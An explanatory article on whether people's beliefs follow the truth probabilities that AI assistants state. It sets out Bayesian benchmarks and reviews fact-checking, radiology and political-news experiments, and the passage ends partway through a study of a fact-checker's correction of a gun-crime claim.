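# Do people's beliefs follow the truth probability an AI assistant states?

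## How far a stated probability should move a belief

AI assistants, including chatbots and automated fact-checkers, now answer many of the questions people have about whether a claim is true. An answer can be a verdict ("false"), a hedged phrase ("probably true") or a number ("81% likely to be true"). The number is a truth probability, which is the assistant's stated probability that a particular claim is true. Probability theory describes fairly exactly how a person should use such a number, which provides a useful standard for comparison with how people use it in experiments.

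Suppose a reader doubts a headline and gives it a 40% chance of being true, and an assistant then puts the chance at 80%. The 40% is the reader's prior belief, the reader's belief after seeing the 80% is the posterior belief, and the difference between the two is the belief update. "Prior" here means only "before the assistant's answer", as *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) notes about its own experiment with AI recommendations. The 40% already reflects whatever else the reader knows.

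A belief follows a stated probability if it moves in the right direction (up after 80%, down after 20%), moves further after 95% than after 60%, and moves by the right amount. People can get the direction right and the amount wrong. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card from one of two decks, one richer in spades and the other in diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. Almost everyone's belief moved in the right direction, and on average it moved further when the card was stronger evidence. But people moved too far after weak cards and not far enough after strong ones. In the working-paper version, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) estimated that the switch from overreaction to underreaction comes at cards that justify a belief of 64%. Their fitted curve implies that a card that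 justifies a belief of 80% takes the average person to about 76%, and one that justifies 95% takes them only to about 88%.

### Bayes' rule for a stated probability

How far a stated probability should move a belief depends partly on whether the assistant's probabilities can be trusted. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so about 80% of the claims given 80% are true. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), which reports a fact-checking experiment, treats calibration as a fairly weak requirement, because anyone with a record of past probabilities and of which claims turned out true can correct the probabilities to fit. An assistant can also be perfectly calibrated and useless, for example if it gives 65% to every claim in a collection where 65% are true. A better-informed assistant gives probabilities closer to 0% or 100% while staying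 calibrated.

How far a stated probability should move a belief also depends on what the reader knows apart from the assistant, which economists call a private signal. The reader might remember an earlier story or run a search. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the reader would be to find it if the claim were true as if it were false. Evidence that favours truth 3 to 2 has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

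Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, is simplest in odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p), so 80% is 4 to 1. In general a person starts from the odds that a claim of this kind is true (the base rate), multiplies by the likelihood ratio of the assistant's number, and multiplies again by the likelihood ratio of the private signal. With a calibrated truth probability x the first two steps collapse into one, because x is already the share of true claims among those that receive that number. The base rate is inside it. What remains is

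posterior odds = x/(1−x) × likelihood ratio of the person's own evidence.

This form of the rule also requires that the person's evidence be independent of the assistant's among true claims, and separately among false ones.

Suppose half of such headlines are true, the reader's own evidence favours truth 3 to 2, and the assistant gives 80%. The reader alone would reach 60%. Combining the two gives odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. This is higher than either estimate because independent pieces of evidence on the same side strengthen each other, so averaging the two to get 70% would be a mistake. If a doubter's evidence instead runs 2 to 3 against the headline, the doubter begins at 40%, the combined odds are 4 × 2/3, and the right posterior is about 73%.

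Multiplying the odds from a reader's own estimate by the odds from the assistant's would count the base rate twice. Suppose 65% of the claims in circulation are true. A reader who puts one of them at 60% has evidence slightly against it, because with no evidence the figure would be 65%. The likelihood ratio for that evidence is about 0.81, so if the assistant says 80%, the reader should end at 76%.

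People who study belief often use the logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1−p)], because this lets them add where they would otherwise multiply. The assistant's 80% has log-odds of 1.39, the 3-to-2 evidence adds 0.41, and the total, 1.79, corresponds to a probability of 86%.

A person with no private signal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the formula returns x, the assistant's number. That person should adopt it, whatever their earlier hunch. Someone who moves only to 65% when a calibrated assistant states 80% is giving weight to a hunch that carries no information about the claim. This can also make their true-or-false judgments less accurate. Someone who judges a claim true when the assistant's number is above 50% and false when it is below will be right on 80% of the claims given 80%, and no policy does better without other evidence.

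Professionals do not always make full use of a stated probability. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny real applications, some with the help of an AI risk score. In their data, the specialists' own reading of an application added nothing to the score's prediction of repayment, so following the score was the best available policy. Yet specialists who saw the exact score fell about ten percentage points short of what perfect use of the information would have achieved. They were predicting repayment rather than judging claims, but the same logic applies.

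All of this assumes that the reader knows the numbers are calibrated. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people do not know how a message relates to the truth, there is no single correct Bayesian answer without further assumptions about what they take the message to mean. A reader who suspects that only 65% of this assistant's "80%" claims are true should treat 80% as 65%. Combined with the 3-to-2 evidence, that gives a belief of about 74%, compared with 86% under full trust. To an observer, this looks like under-response, which means moving less towards the assistant's probability than the evidence in it warrants, but if the suspicion is correct, the reader has moved by the right amount.

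### When the assistant has already counted the reader's evidence

If the reader at 60% got the 3-to-2 evidence from a news agency report that the assistant's 80% already takes into account, the report adds no new information. Its likelihood ratio, given the assistant's number, is 1, so the right posterior is 80%, not 86%. If half of the reader's evidence (on the log-odds scale) is new, the right posterior is 83%.

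The difference looks small, but it can change a judgment. Suppose the assistant states a probability of 45% that already takes the report into account, so the claim is more likely false than true. A reader who counts the report a second time gets 55% and judges the claim true.

The overlap between people's evidence and an assistant's varies by task. Agarwal and colleagues compared the fact-checking AI's probabilities with the judgments of people who could not see them, and found correlations of 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones, which depart only mildly from independence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities of disease. Overlap was built into this task because the radiologists and the AI looked at the same images. In the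 model of belief that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and also treated it as independent of their own reading.

The radiology paper proves that the AI's help still improves people's judgments if their only error is giving it too little weight. Ignoring the overlap is worse because, for some combinations of evidence, it leaves people less accurate than they would have been without help.

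### Weights above and below one

To measure how far people depart from Bayes' rule, researchers mostly use a generalised version of it that goes back to the economist David Grether. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, was testing a claim from psychology that people ignore base rates when they revise beliefs, and he confirmed it for participants who were inexperienced or had no money at stake. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, sets out the rule that underlies Grether's analysis: keep the form of Bayes' rule, but let each log-odds term carry its own weight. For a reader with an assistant, and a base rate of one half, that gives

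log-odds of posterior = a × ln[x/(1−x)] + b × ln(likelihood ratio of own evidence).

(With any other base rate, the base rate gets a term and a weight too.) Bayes' rule is the case where both weights are 1. A weight below 1 means that the person treats that piece of evidence as weaker than it is, and a weight above 1 means that they treat it as stronger. With the 3-to-2 evidence and an 80% from the assistant, the reader ends at 75% if a = 0.5, 86% if a = 1, and 92% if a = 1.5.

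Having two separate weights, rather than a single balance between them, matters because distrust of the assistant and overconfidence in one's own evidence can produce the same answer. The doubter described earlier should move from 40% to 73% but stops at 64%. The doubter might be giving the assistant's number only about 0.7 of its full weight, or giving it full weight but counting the contrary evidence twice (b = 2). Estimating the weights separately takes many claims on which people's own evidence varies, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky go on to do with their fact-checkers.

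The nearest large body of evidence on what weights to expect comes from experiments with urns and poker chips. Benjamin retells an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards. One urn holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, another holds the reverse, and someone draws eight red and four blue from one of them. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80%, but the correct answer is 97%. An answer of 75% corresponds to a weight of about a third. Benjamin pooled problems of this type from 16 papers, found an average weight of 0.20 (0.38 where participants earned money for accuracy), and concluded that moving too little is by far the more common error.

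Seeing one number from an assistant is more like seeing a single chip drawn from an urn than a dozen, and people underweight a single draw less. In single-draw problems, Benjamin's average weight was 0.70, or 0.86 with money at stake. If an assistant stated 80%, those weights would leave a person with no other evidence at 73% or 77%. This is only a rough guide. People in urn experiments have to work out how strong the evidence is, but people shown a probability don't, so their weights might be closer to 1. The weight may also depend on the strength of the evidence, since in the card experiments it was above 1 for weak evidence and below 1 for strong evidence.

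### Weight of advice, discernment and what a study has to record

Research on advice uses a simpler measure, the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and revises. The weight is the distance moved divided by the distance to the advice: (final − initial)/(advice − initial). Someone who guesses that two cities are 500 km apart, hears 600 and settles on 540 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, reports a typical weight of 0.37. The weight was 0.32 when the advisor's description suggested low quality and 0.48 when it suggested high quality.

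The measure works well for distances between cities, since the truth often lies between two people's guesses. But when two people give probabilities, the best estimate from their combined evidence can be higher or lower than both. The table gives the correct response to a calibrated 80% for readers with different priors, if half of all such claims are true and each prior rests on evidence independent of the assistant's.

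| Prior belief | Correct posterior | Update, in points | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | +30 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 73% | +33 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 80% | +30 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 86% | +26 | 1.29 |
| 90% | 97% | +7 | −0.73 |

All five readers follow Bayes' rule exactly and move by the same 1.39 in log-odds, but their weights of advice range from above 1 to below zero. The reader who starts at 90% gets a negative weight for moving up, away from the advice. Moving up is correct, because an independent 80% is further evidence for the claim. So a low average weight of advice in a study of truth probabilities does not by itself prove that people moved too little.

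Neither measure shows whether people ended up better informed. Researchers measure that with discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Beliefs can change a lot with no gain in discernment. If an assistant gives 80% to every claim in a set where only half are true, readers who start at 50% and adopt its number raise their belief by 30 points on true and false claims alike. Discernment can also improve when the mean update is zero. If a calibrated assistant gives 80% to half the claims and 20% to the rest, readers who adopt its numbers still average 50%, but their discernment rises from zero to 36 points.

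People's beliefs can move towards an AI's stated probabilities without becoming more accurate, and bad calibration is not the only possible reason. In the radiology experiment, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists' stated probabilities shifted towards the AI's, but their average diagnostic quality did not improve. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists did better with the AI's help when it was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain.

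To measure whether people follow a truth probability as far as they should, a study has to record the probability it displayed, people's beliefs about the claim with and without that probability, and whether the claim was true. People's unaided beliefs are the only direct measure of their own evidence, but asking for them first may anchor people to their initial answers. One of the radiology designs avoided this problem by having the same doctor read the same case with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. Researchers need to know whether the claims were true to score the answers, to check that the displayed probabilities were calibrated for the claims people saw, and to work out how informative people's unaided beliefs were and how much they overlapped with the assistant's. If a study shows only a verdict, researchers can still tell which way people moved, but to tell how far they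 should have moved, they also need to know how often such verdicts are right, because "true" could stand for any probability from 55% to 99%.

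## An experiment that showed people a calibrated probability

In July and September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues paid 3,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements were true. In most cases, they showed participants an AI's probability that the statement was true. They made sure these probabilities were calibrated, told participants so, and quizzed them on what calibration meant. The experiment therefore comes close to the simplest case of Bayes' rule, in which participants only have to combine a trustworthy probability with their own evidence.

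### The statements, the AI and the task

The statements came from FEVEROUS, a public database of about 80,000 claims that annotators wrote from passages and tables in Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it. Agarwal and colleagues dropped the unsettled claims, claims with spelling or grammatical errors, and claims whose truth changes over time, such as those that mention someone's age. That left 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true.

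The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI language model in mid-2024, without access to the internet. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The researchers gave GPT-4o the words "True or False:" followed by a statement, and compared the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as the next token:

raw score = P("true") / [P("true") + P("false")].

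If the model assigns a 60% probability to "true" and 20% to "false", the raw score is 75%. The raw scores were not calibrated, so the researchers sorted them into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. For example, if 68% of the statements with raw scores near 75% were true, participants would see 68%.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and aimed to match US adults on age, sex and ethnicity. Participants saw one statement at a time, along with the AI's probability, a link to a Google search on the statement's subject, and a slider for their own probability. They could use any outside source. A slider position above 50% counted as a judgment of "true". After each answer, participants saw the AI's probability, their own answer and the correct one.

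Participants earned 35 cents for each correct judgment. They could also win $20 in a lottery, and their chance of winning rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. Under this payment rule, people earn the most on average by stating what they believe.

### Where people beat the AI and where they fell short

The first stage produced 45,030 answers from 1,501 participants, all given with the AI's probability on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues summarised them with a function, V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI displays the probability x. They compared V(x) with the accuracy of someone who simply follows the AI, which is max(x, 1−x), so 80% for statements given a probability of 80% or 20%.

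Someone who follows Bayes' rule does no worse than max(x, 1−x) on average, because they override the AI only when their own evidence makes the opposite judgment more likely to be right. So if V(x) is below that, people are giving the AI's number too little weight compared with their own evidence.

Overall, participants judged 73.5% of statements correctly, and they would have scored 73.3% by following the AI. These scores are close because two differences cancel out. The table gives first-stage estimates of V(x) at five displayed probabilities.

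| Probability on the screen | Correct if following the AI | Correct among participants |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

When the AI was unsure, participants did better than its number alone. A stated probability of 50% is no better than a coin toss, but participants who saw it were right 62% of the time. When the number was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it.

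In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring said that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Overriding a calibrated 95% is right when a person has evidence against the statement that is stronger than 19 to 1. A Wikipedia article that flatly contradicts the statement might be that strong.

But participants were often overconfident. Of the statements they rated as definitely false (0% on the slider), 29% were true, and of those they rated as definitely true, 16% were false. People who had not consulted an outside source were especially overconfident.

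Participants also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent an average of 47 seconds on a statement, but about 40% less time when the AI displayed 100% than when it displayed 50%. Working less is partly sensible, because research helps less when the answer is already nearly certain. Reduced effort alone also cannot explain why people did worse than the AI, since someone who does no research can match its accuracy by copying the number. People lose accuracy when they do little research and still override the AI.

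To measure how much accuracy participants lost through faulty updating, Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical classifier that judged each statement as accurately as it could from the AI's number and the participant's slider answer. It was right on 75.3% of statements, compared with 73.3% for participants who saw the AI's number (both stages combined). Closing that gap would remove 7.7% of participants' errors. This is a lower bound on the errors due to faulty updating, because participants had all the information the classifier used, and possibly more, so they would have been at least as accurate if they had combined it correctly.

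### Judgments with and without the number

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition, they learned only that about 65% of the statements were true, and they judged 68.9% correctly. Seeing the AI's exact probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, to 72.3%, slightly below the 73.3% they would have scored by following the AI.

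The probabilities participants stated also improved. The average distance between the slider and the correct answer (0% or 100%) fell from 37 to 34 points. With the AI's number on the screen, the average slider position was 63%. Together, the 34-point distance and the 63% average imply that participants rated true statements at about 72% on average and false ones at about 45%, a discernment of 27 points.

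Another condition replaced the AI's exact probability with one of three numbers. Participants saw 24% if the AI's probability was below 40%, 57% if it was between 40% and 67%, and 81% if it was higher. Each number was the share of true statements in its group, so all three were calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues added this condition between the stages because they predicted from the first-stage results that it would work almost as well as the exact probability. It did, with an accuracy of 72.5%. The three groups resemble labels such as "likely false" and "likely true", but the researchers showed numbers so that wording would not affect the comparison.

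The condition without an AI probability used the same groups of statements, so comparing accuracy shows the effect of each number. For statements that the AI put below 40%, accuracy was 61% without a number and 73% when participants saw "24%". For statements it put at 68% or more, accuracy rose from 74% to 78% when participants saw "81%". Following the AI's number would have given 76% and 81%, so participants gained 12 of the 15 available percentage points on the low group and 4 of the 7 on the high group. A high number probably helped less because participants already knew that most of the statements were true.

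Showing less detail can improve decisions. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment with loan specialists, a signal with only two values produced better decisions than the exact risk score. The specialists had nothing to add to the score, so anything that made them follow it more often improved their decisions. The fact-checkers, however, had useful evidence of their own, and to use it well they needed to know how confident the AI was. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a two-value signal would also maximise how often fact-checkers agreed with the AI, but that the exact number is better for accuracy.

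In the last two conditions, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and left the rest to participants. Accuracy was 74.9% when participants saw the AI's probability for each remaining statement, and 74.7% when they saw only the share of those statements that were true. The difference is not statistically significant, so people gained almost nothing from seeing the exact probability when the AI was unsure.

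In the second stage, seeing the exact probability also reduced participants' effort. They used outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw it and 69% when they did not, and they spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48. They saved more time when the AI was confident, with a reduction of seven seconds when its probability was above 75% but only one second when it was between 25% and 75%.

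This reduced effort made participants' own judgments only slightly less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that displaying the AI's probability reduced how often participants would have been right from their own evidence alone by 0.1 points on average. The drop was 2.7 points for statements that the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true, but those were rare.

### Whether people distrusted the AI or overrated themselves

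People who are less accurate than the AI might be giving its number too little weight (which Agarwal and colleagues call AI neglect) or their own evidence too much (overconfidence). True-or-false judgments cannot show which, because both errors can lead to the same verdict. Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% probability of being true, and a participant finds evidence that favours its being false by 4 to 1. The correct odds that it is true are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of 69%, so the participant should still judge it true. A participant who counts that evidence twice gets odds of 9 × 1/16, a probability of 36%, and judges it false. A participant who weighs the evidence correctly but gives the AI's number only half its weight in log-odds also judges it false, because the odds are then 3 × 1/4, a probability of 43%.

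The slider answers are more informative because they show how far people's beliefs moved as well as which side of 50% they ended on. But Agarwal and colleagues did not ask for a belief before showing the number, and no participant judged the same statement twice. The experiment therefore did not measure how any individual's belief changed, and they had to reconstruct people's own evidence statistically.

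The researchers began with the condition in which participants saw no AI probability. For each slider answer, they calculated how often statements given that answer were true. If statements that people put at 95% were true only 80% of the time, the evidence behind a "95%" answer was worth 80%. They used this to measure the real strength of each participant's evidence, then estimated how it varied with the truth of the statement, the participant's effort and the AI's undisclosed probability.

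They then used those estimates to predict the evidence of participants who did see the AI's number, allowing for their lower effort. Finally, they matched answers to evidence by rank. Among answers to statements displayed at 80%, for example, they assumed that the tenth-lowest answer in every hundred came from the participant with the tenth-weakest evidence for the statement. If that evidence alone implied a probability of 40% and the answer was 55%, then people with the same evidence who see 80% must answer 55%. Repeating this for every rank and every displayed number gave an estimate of the rule people used to combine their own evidence with the AI's number.

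The estimated rule shows strong overconfidence and only slight AI neglect. People's log-odds moved nearly as much as Bayes' rule requires when only the AI's number changed, but much too far when only their own evidence changed. Agarwal and colleagues also fitted Grether's simpler rule and found a weight of 0.8 on the AI's number and 1.6 on people's own evidence, whereas Bayes' rule puts a weight of 1 on each.

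With these weights, the participant in the example ends at 39% and wrongly judges the statement false. Raising the weight on the AI's number to 1 brings the belief only to 49%, so the verdict is still wrong. Lowering the weight on the participant's own evidence to 1 brings it to 59%, which makes the verdict correct. The full model shows a similar pattern across the whole experiment. Perfect updating would have raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while removing overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 and removing AI neglect by 0.1. Displaying exaggerated probabilities might offset the under-response, but that would stop working once people noticed.

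### How much rests on the assumptions

The analysis treats a person's evidence as a single number and assumes that everyone who makes the same measured effort gets evidence of the same quality. It also assumes that the AI's displayed probability affects that evidence only by changing how long people spend, whether they click the Google link and whether they say they used an outside source. Finally, it assumes that all participants combine the AI's number and their own evidence by the same rule, and that stronger evidence for a statement always leads to a higher answer.

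Some of these assumptions are doubtful. A person who sees "90%" might search for the usual time but look mainly for confirmation, and none of the effort measures would detect that. People also reported using the AI in very different ways. One participant wrote that they had stopped looking at its probabilities, while another looked at them when stuck and "just went with that answer". The method would fit a single rule to both participants. Splitting the sample shows that the differences matter, since participants who did better on the comprehension questions also gained more from their own judgment. With three displayed numbers, their predicted accuracy was 75.0%, compared with 71.5% for the others.

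The weight of 1.6 may also partly reflect careless answers. If people set the slider somewhat randomly, their answers will be more spread out than their evidence justifies, and the method will count the extra spread as overconfidence. These data can't be used to distinguish a participant who drags the slider to 100% without much thought from one who overrates a half-remembered fact.

Errors in the database could also make participants look more overconfident than they were. The researchers reviewed 50 random statements, disagreed with three of the labels and could not settle three others. A participant who looked up a mislabelled statement and answered correctly would have counted as confidently wrong. At that rate, though, bad labels could explain only part of the 29% of "definitely false" statements that were labelled true.

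Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) registered a pre-analysis plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, before the experiment began. It included the estimate of V(x), the measures of effort and a comparison with ideal updating, but not the split between overconfidence and AI neglect. The finding that people gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence is therefore more secure than the explanation for it. The explanation has some independent support, because participants' extreme answers were too extreme even before any modelling.

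### Why radiologists made a different mistake

Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment, which had the opposite result. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists gave the AI's prediction a weight of only 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, which was close to the correct value. In the study's first version, from 2023, the team had already attributed the under-response to radiologists neglecting the AI.

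The table applies the weights from each experiment to an AI probability of 90%, assuming that half of all such statements are true and that the person's evidence is independent of the AI's.

| Person's own evidence | Bayes' rule | Fact-checkers' weights | Radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 85% | 64% |
| 4 to 1 for "true" | 97% | 98% | 86% |
| 4 to 1 for "false" | 69% | 39% | 34% |

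People with either set of weights reach the wrong verdict when their evidence conflicts with the AI's number. The two sets lead to different beliefs when people have no evidence or their evidence agrees with the AI. A person who knows nothing about a claim comes close to adopting the AI's 90% with the fact-checkers' weights, but stays much nearer to 50% with the radiologists' weights. This matters for everyday use because people often ask an assistant about things they know little about.

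Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Moehring told Krass that radiologists learn how reliable their own impressions are because they read so many X-rays. That is plausible, but the experiments also gave participants different information. The fact-checkers were told that the AI's probabilities were calibrated, answered questions about it, and saw the correct answer after every statement. The radiologists' training covered how accurate the AI had been in earlier research and showed them its output for 50 example patients. Better information about the AI might explain why the fact-checkers gave its number more weight. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give professionals and amateurs the same task and the same information.

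The estimates also come from different kinds of data. The radiology researchers could observe doctors' unaided beliefs about the same cases instead of reconstructing them. They mostly used those probabilities without correction, whereas the fact-checking analysis first corrected people's answers for overconfidence. That choice could have made the radiologists look less overconfident than they were. But the radiology results hold up when the researchers correct the doctors' probabilities in a similar way, so the difference in method is unlikely to explain the whole contrast.

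In both experiments, people gave the AI's number less weight than their own evidence: about half as much among the fact-checkers and 0.3 times as much among the radiologists. People treat information from other people similarly. In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues found in three experiments that people respond much less to information someone else discovered than to equally relevant information they discovered themselves. This held even when they saw the other person's information directly, so poor communication cannot be the reason. The preference for one's own evidence may therefore have little to do with AI.

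### What a more accurate AI would change

GPT-4o was right on 73.3% of the statements, and newer models can do much better. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from mid-2026, on 5,000 of the same statements. They asked it directly for a probability, let it search the web, and recalibrated its answers. It judged 86.4% of the statements correctly.

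Sol's true accuracy is probably even higher. The researchers checked 20 of the statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, and the database label was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If the same proportion holds for the other disagreements, Sol's real error rate is about 5%, not 14%.

No participants saw Sol's probabilities, but V(x) can be used to predict how well people would do with them. If people responded to each displayed number as they did in 2024, they would judge 83.0% of the statements correctly with Sol's help, compared with 86.4% if they followed it. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives people 74.1%, slightly above the AI's 73.3%. The result reverses because most of Sol's probabilities are in ranges where people do worse than they would by following the number, and few are near 50%, where people's own evidence helps. The best division of the statements between people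 and Sol would give people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%.

The prediction assumes that people would treat "90%" from Sol exactly as they treated "90%" from GPT-4o, but they might defer more to a model with a better reputation. GPT-4o also worked from memory while participants relied heavily on Google and Wikipedia, which helps explain why its judgments and theirs were only weakly correlated. Sol can search the web, so it and the participants might often read the same article. People would then disagree with the AI less often, which would reduce the damage from overconfidence, but they would also have less to add when it was unsure.

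All of these estimates come from politically neutral statements that people could often check in under a minute, and participants had no reason beyond the payment to care about the answers. Agarwal and colleagues leave politically charged claims to future research. People may hold firm beliefs about such claims before they see the AI's number, and they may want a particular answer to be true.

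## Political leanings, prior convictions and other people's judgments

A news story about immigration or guns can support or undermine a position the reader already holds. That position may reflect what the reader has learned about the subject, so it can be a legitimate reason to find the story more or less credible. Two readers with different politics may therefore hold different beliefs after seeing the same truth probability, even if both used it correctly.

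### A truth probability next to political news

In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi put truth probabilities next to political news in a laboratory at LUISS, a university in Rome. The 76 participants each classified 30 short news items as true or false, in three phases of ten. In the first phase, the false items were claims that had circulated publicly before fact-checkers debunked them. In the second, ChatGPT wrote the false items, but participants did not know this. In the third, ChatGPT again wrote the false items, and every item came with a line giving an AI's probability that it was true, from 5% to 95%.

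The probabilities came from Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. Manghi told participants only that an AI system had produced them, not how accurate it was. Each phase contained seven true and three false items. Participants got no feedback on their answers. The computer picked one answer at random from each of the three phases, and participants earned €5 for each of these that was correct.

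To measure how well each news item suited each reader's politics, Manghi asked participants for their positions on immigration, economic policy, LGBT rights, and the EU and NATO. Manghi scored each position from −1 (the progressive end) to +1 (the conservative end), and each item as −1 or +1, depending on which side it would support if true. Multiplying the two numbers gives the item's ideological congruence for that reader. For someone at 0.8 on immigration, a story about excessive migration has a congruence of 0.8, and a story that supports more open borders has −0.8.

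People are more likely to err when a false story fits their politics or a true story does not. Manghi therefore built an index called congruence bias, which equals a story's congruence with the reader's politics if the story is false and minus that congruence if it is true. The index is positive when the reader's politics favour the wrong answer and negative when they favour the right one.

The table shows how participants did in each phase. Manghi reports errors as shares of all answers, but the table shows them converted into shares of the true items and of the false items.

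| Phase | Correct answers | True items rejected | False items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: human-written false news | 82% | 14% | 29% |
| 2: AI-written false news | 84% | 12% | 26% |
| 3: AI-written false news, with a truth probability | 80% | 18% | 25% |

People were no more accurate when the AI's probability was on the screen. Between the second and third phases, the share of all answers that wrongly rejected a true item rose by 4.1 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The rise from the first phase to the third was only 2.7 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.16). Manghi suggests that seeing an AI check every item made participants warier of news in general. They might have had a lower prior belief in each story, or demanded more certainty before answering "true", but true-or-false answers can't distinguish between the two.

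Politics also mattered more in the third phase than in the first. Moving from no political push to the strongest push towards the wrong answer raised the chance of an error by 6.3 percentage points in the first phase and 15.2 in the third, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.022). At the third-phase rate, a reader at either political extreme would be about 30 points more likely to misjudge a story when the truth went against their side than when it favoured it.

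This does not establish that the AI's probability made people more partisan. All participants went through the phases in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected judgments in the third. Each phase also had its own pool of only 16 stories, and nobody judged the third-phase stories without seeing the AI's probability. The results would look the same if those stories happened to provoke stronger political reactions. For example, 36% of the items participants saw in the third phase were about LGBT rights, compared with 18% in the first.

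Adjusting for topic, political direction and veracity lowers the estimate only from 8.9 to 8.7 points, but it can't remove differences in how believable individual stories were. Manghi's standard errors also allow for variation between participants but not for which 16 stories happened to be in each phase, so the result is less certain than its p-value suggests. A control group that judged the same stories without seeing the AI's number would have made the comparison much stronger.

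### Partial mistrust

Manghi also asked how participants used the stated probabilities, and set out several possibilities. A reader with full trust takes each probability at face value, and a reader with full mistrust ignores them all. A reader with partial mistrust has two cut-offs, one below 50% and one above it, and uses only the probabilities outside them. When a probability falls between the cut-offs, this reader keeps the belief they formed from the story itself.

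Partial mistrust can be selective or non-selective. A selective reader ignores a weak number only when it goes against the answer their politics favour, while a non-selective reader ignores weak numbers whether or not they go against that answer.

To compare these possibilities, Manghi defined a weak signal as a displayed probability between 35% and 65%. Participants' error rate was 26.4 points higher on items with weak signals (p = 0.002), or 15.8 points higher after adjustment for the items' characteristics (p = 0.099). With a wider definition, from 20% to 80%, the increase was 8.3 points before adjustment (p = 0.15) and 15.0 points after it (p = 0.018). The effect of a weak signal did not grow significantly with congruence bias, so Manghi concludes that participants disregarded weak signals non-selectively. However, the estimate of that interaction is very imprecise (−7.8 points, with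 a standard error of 15.3), so the study could have missed a sizeable political difference.

A more basic problem with the test is that readers who fully trusted the AI would also make more errors on weak signals, because following a calibrated 55% means being wrong 45% of the time. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues also made more errors near 50%, even though they knew the probabilities were calibrated. Grok may also have been unsure about the same stories that people found hard, as Manghi acknowledges. Only Grok's least decisive outputs fell between 35% and 65%, so the main estimate may depend on very few stories.

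Stronger support from the AI for the correct answer did little to reduce errors, which is the better evidence against full trust. Ten more points of support were associated with only 1.0 point fewer errors (p = 0.72). This estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about six points fewer errors to four points more. The AI's support may also have helped less when people's politics favoured the wrong answer (p = 0.054), but the evidence for this weakened after adjustment for item characteristics (p = 0.17).

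In a larger experiment that used labels instead of numbers, ratings of political headlines varied strongly with the AI's assessment. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw each headline with a label from ChatGPT of accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. In that group, the label accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The interaction between the label and the headline's fit with the reader's politics accounted for only about 1%.

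Some of the label's apparent effect probably comes from the headlines themselves, because ChatGPT did not assign labels at random and the headlines it called accurate may have looked more believable anyway. Hoq and colleagues mention further statistical models in which favourable labels raised ratings and unfavourable ones lowered them, but they do not report the estimates. Still, the experiment gives little sign that people accept an AI's assessment only when it suits their politics.

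### A correction about guns

Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, studied a single false claim on a subject that divides Americans. In the first of two studies, 302 US adults gave their views on gun control and AI. They then read that a fall in gun ownership had led to Kentucky's lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years, and estimated how accurate an automated fact-checker would be on such a claim. Their estimates averaged 70% but ranged from 0% to 100%. Participants then saw the fact-checker's correction, which was that gun ownership had not changed over the period and so could not explain the fall in crime.

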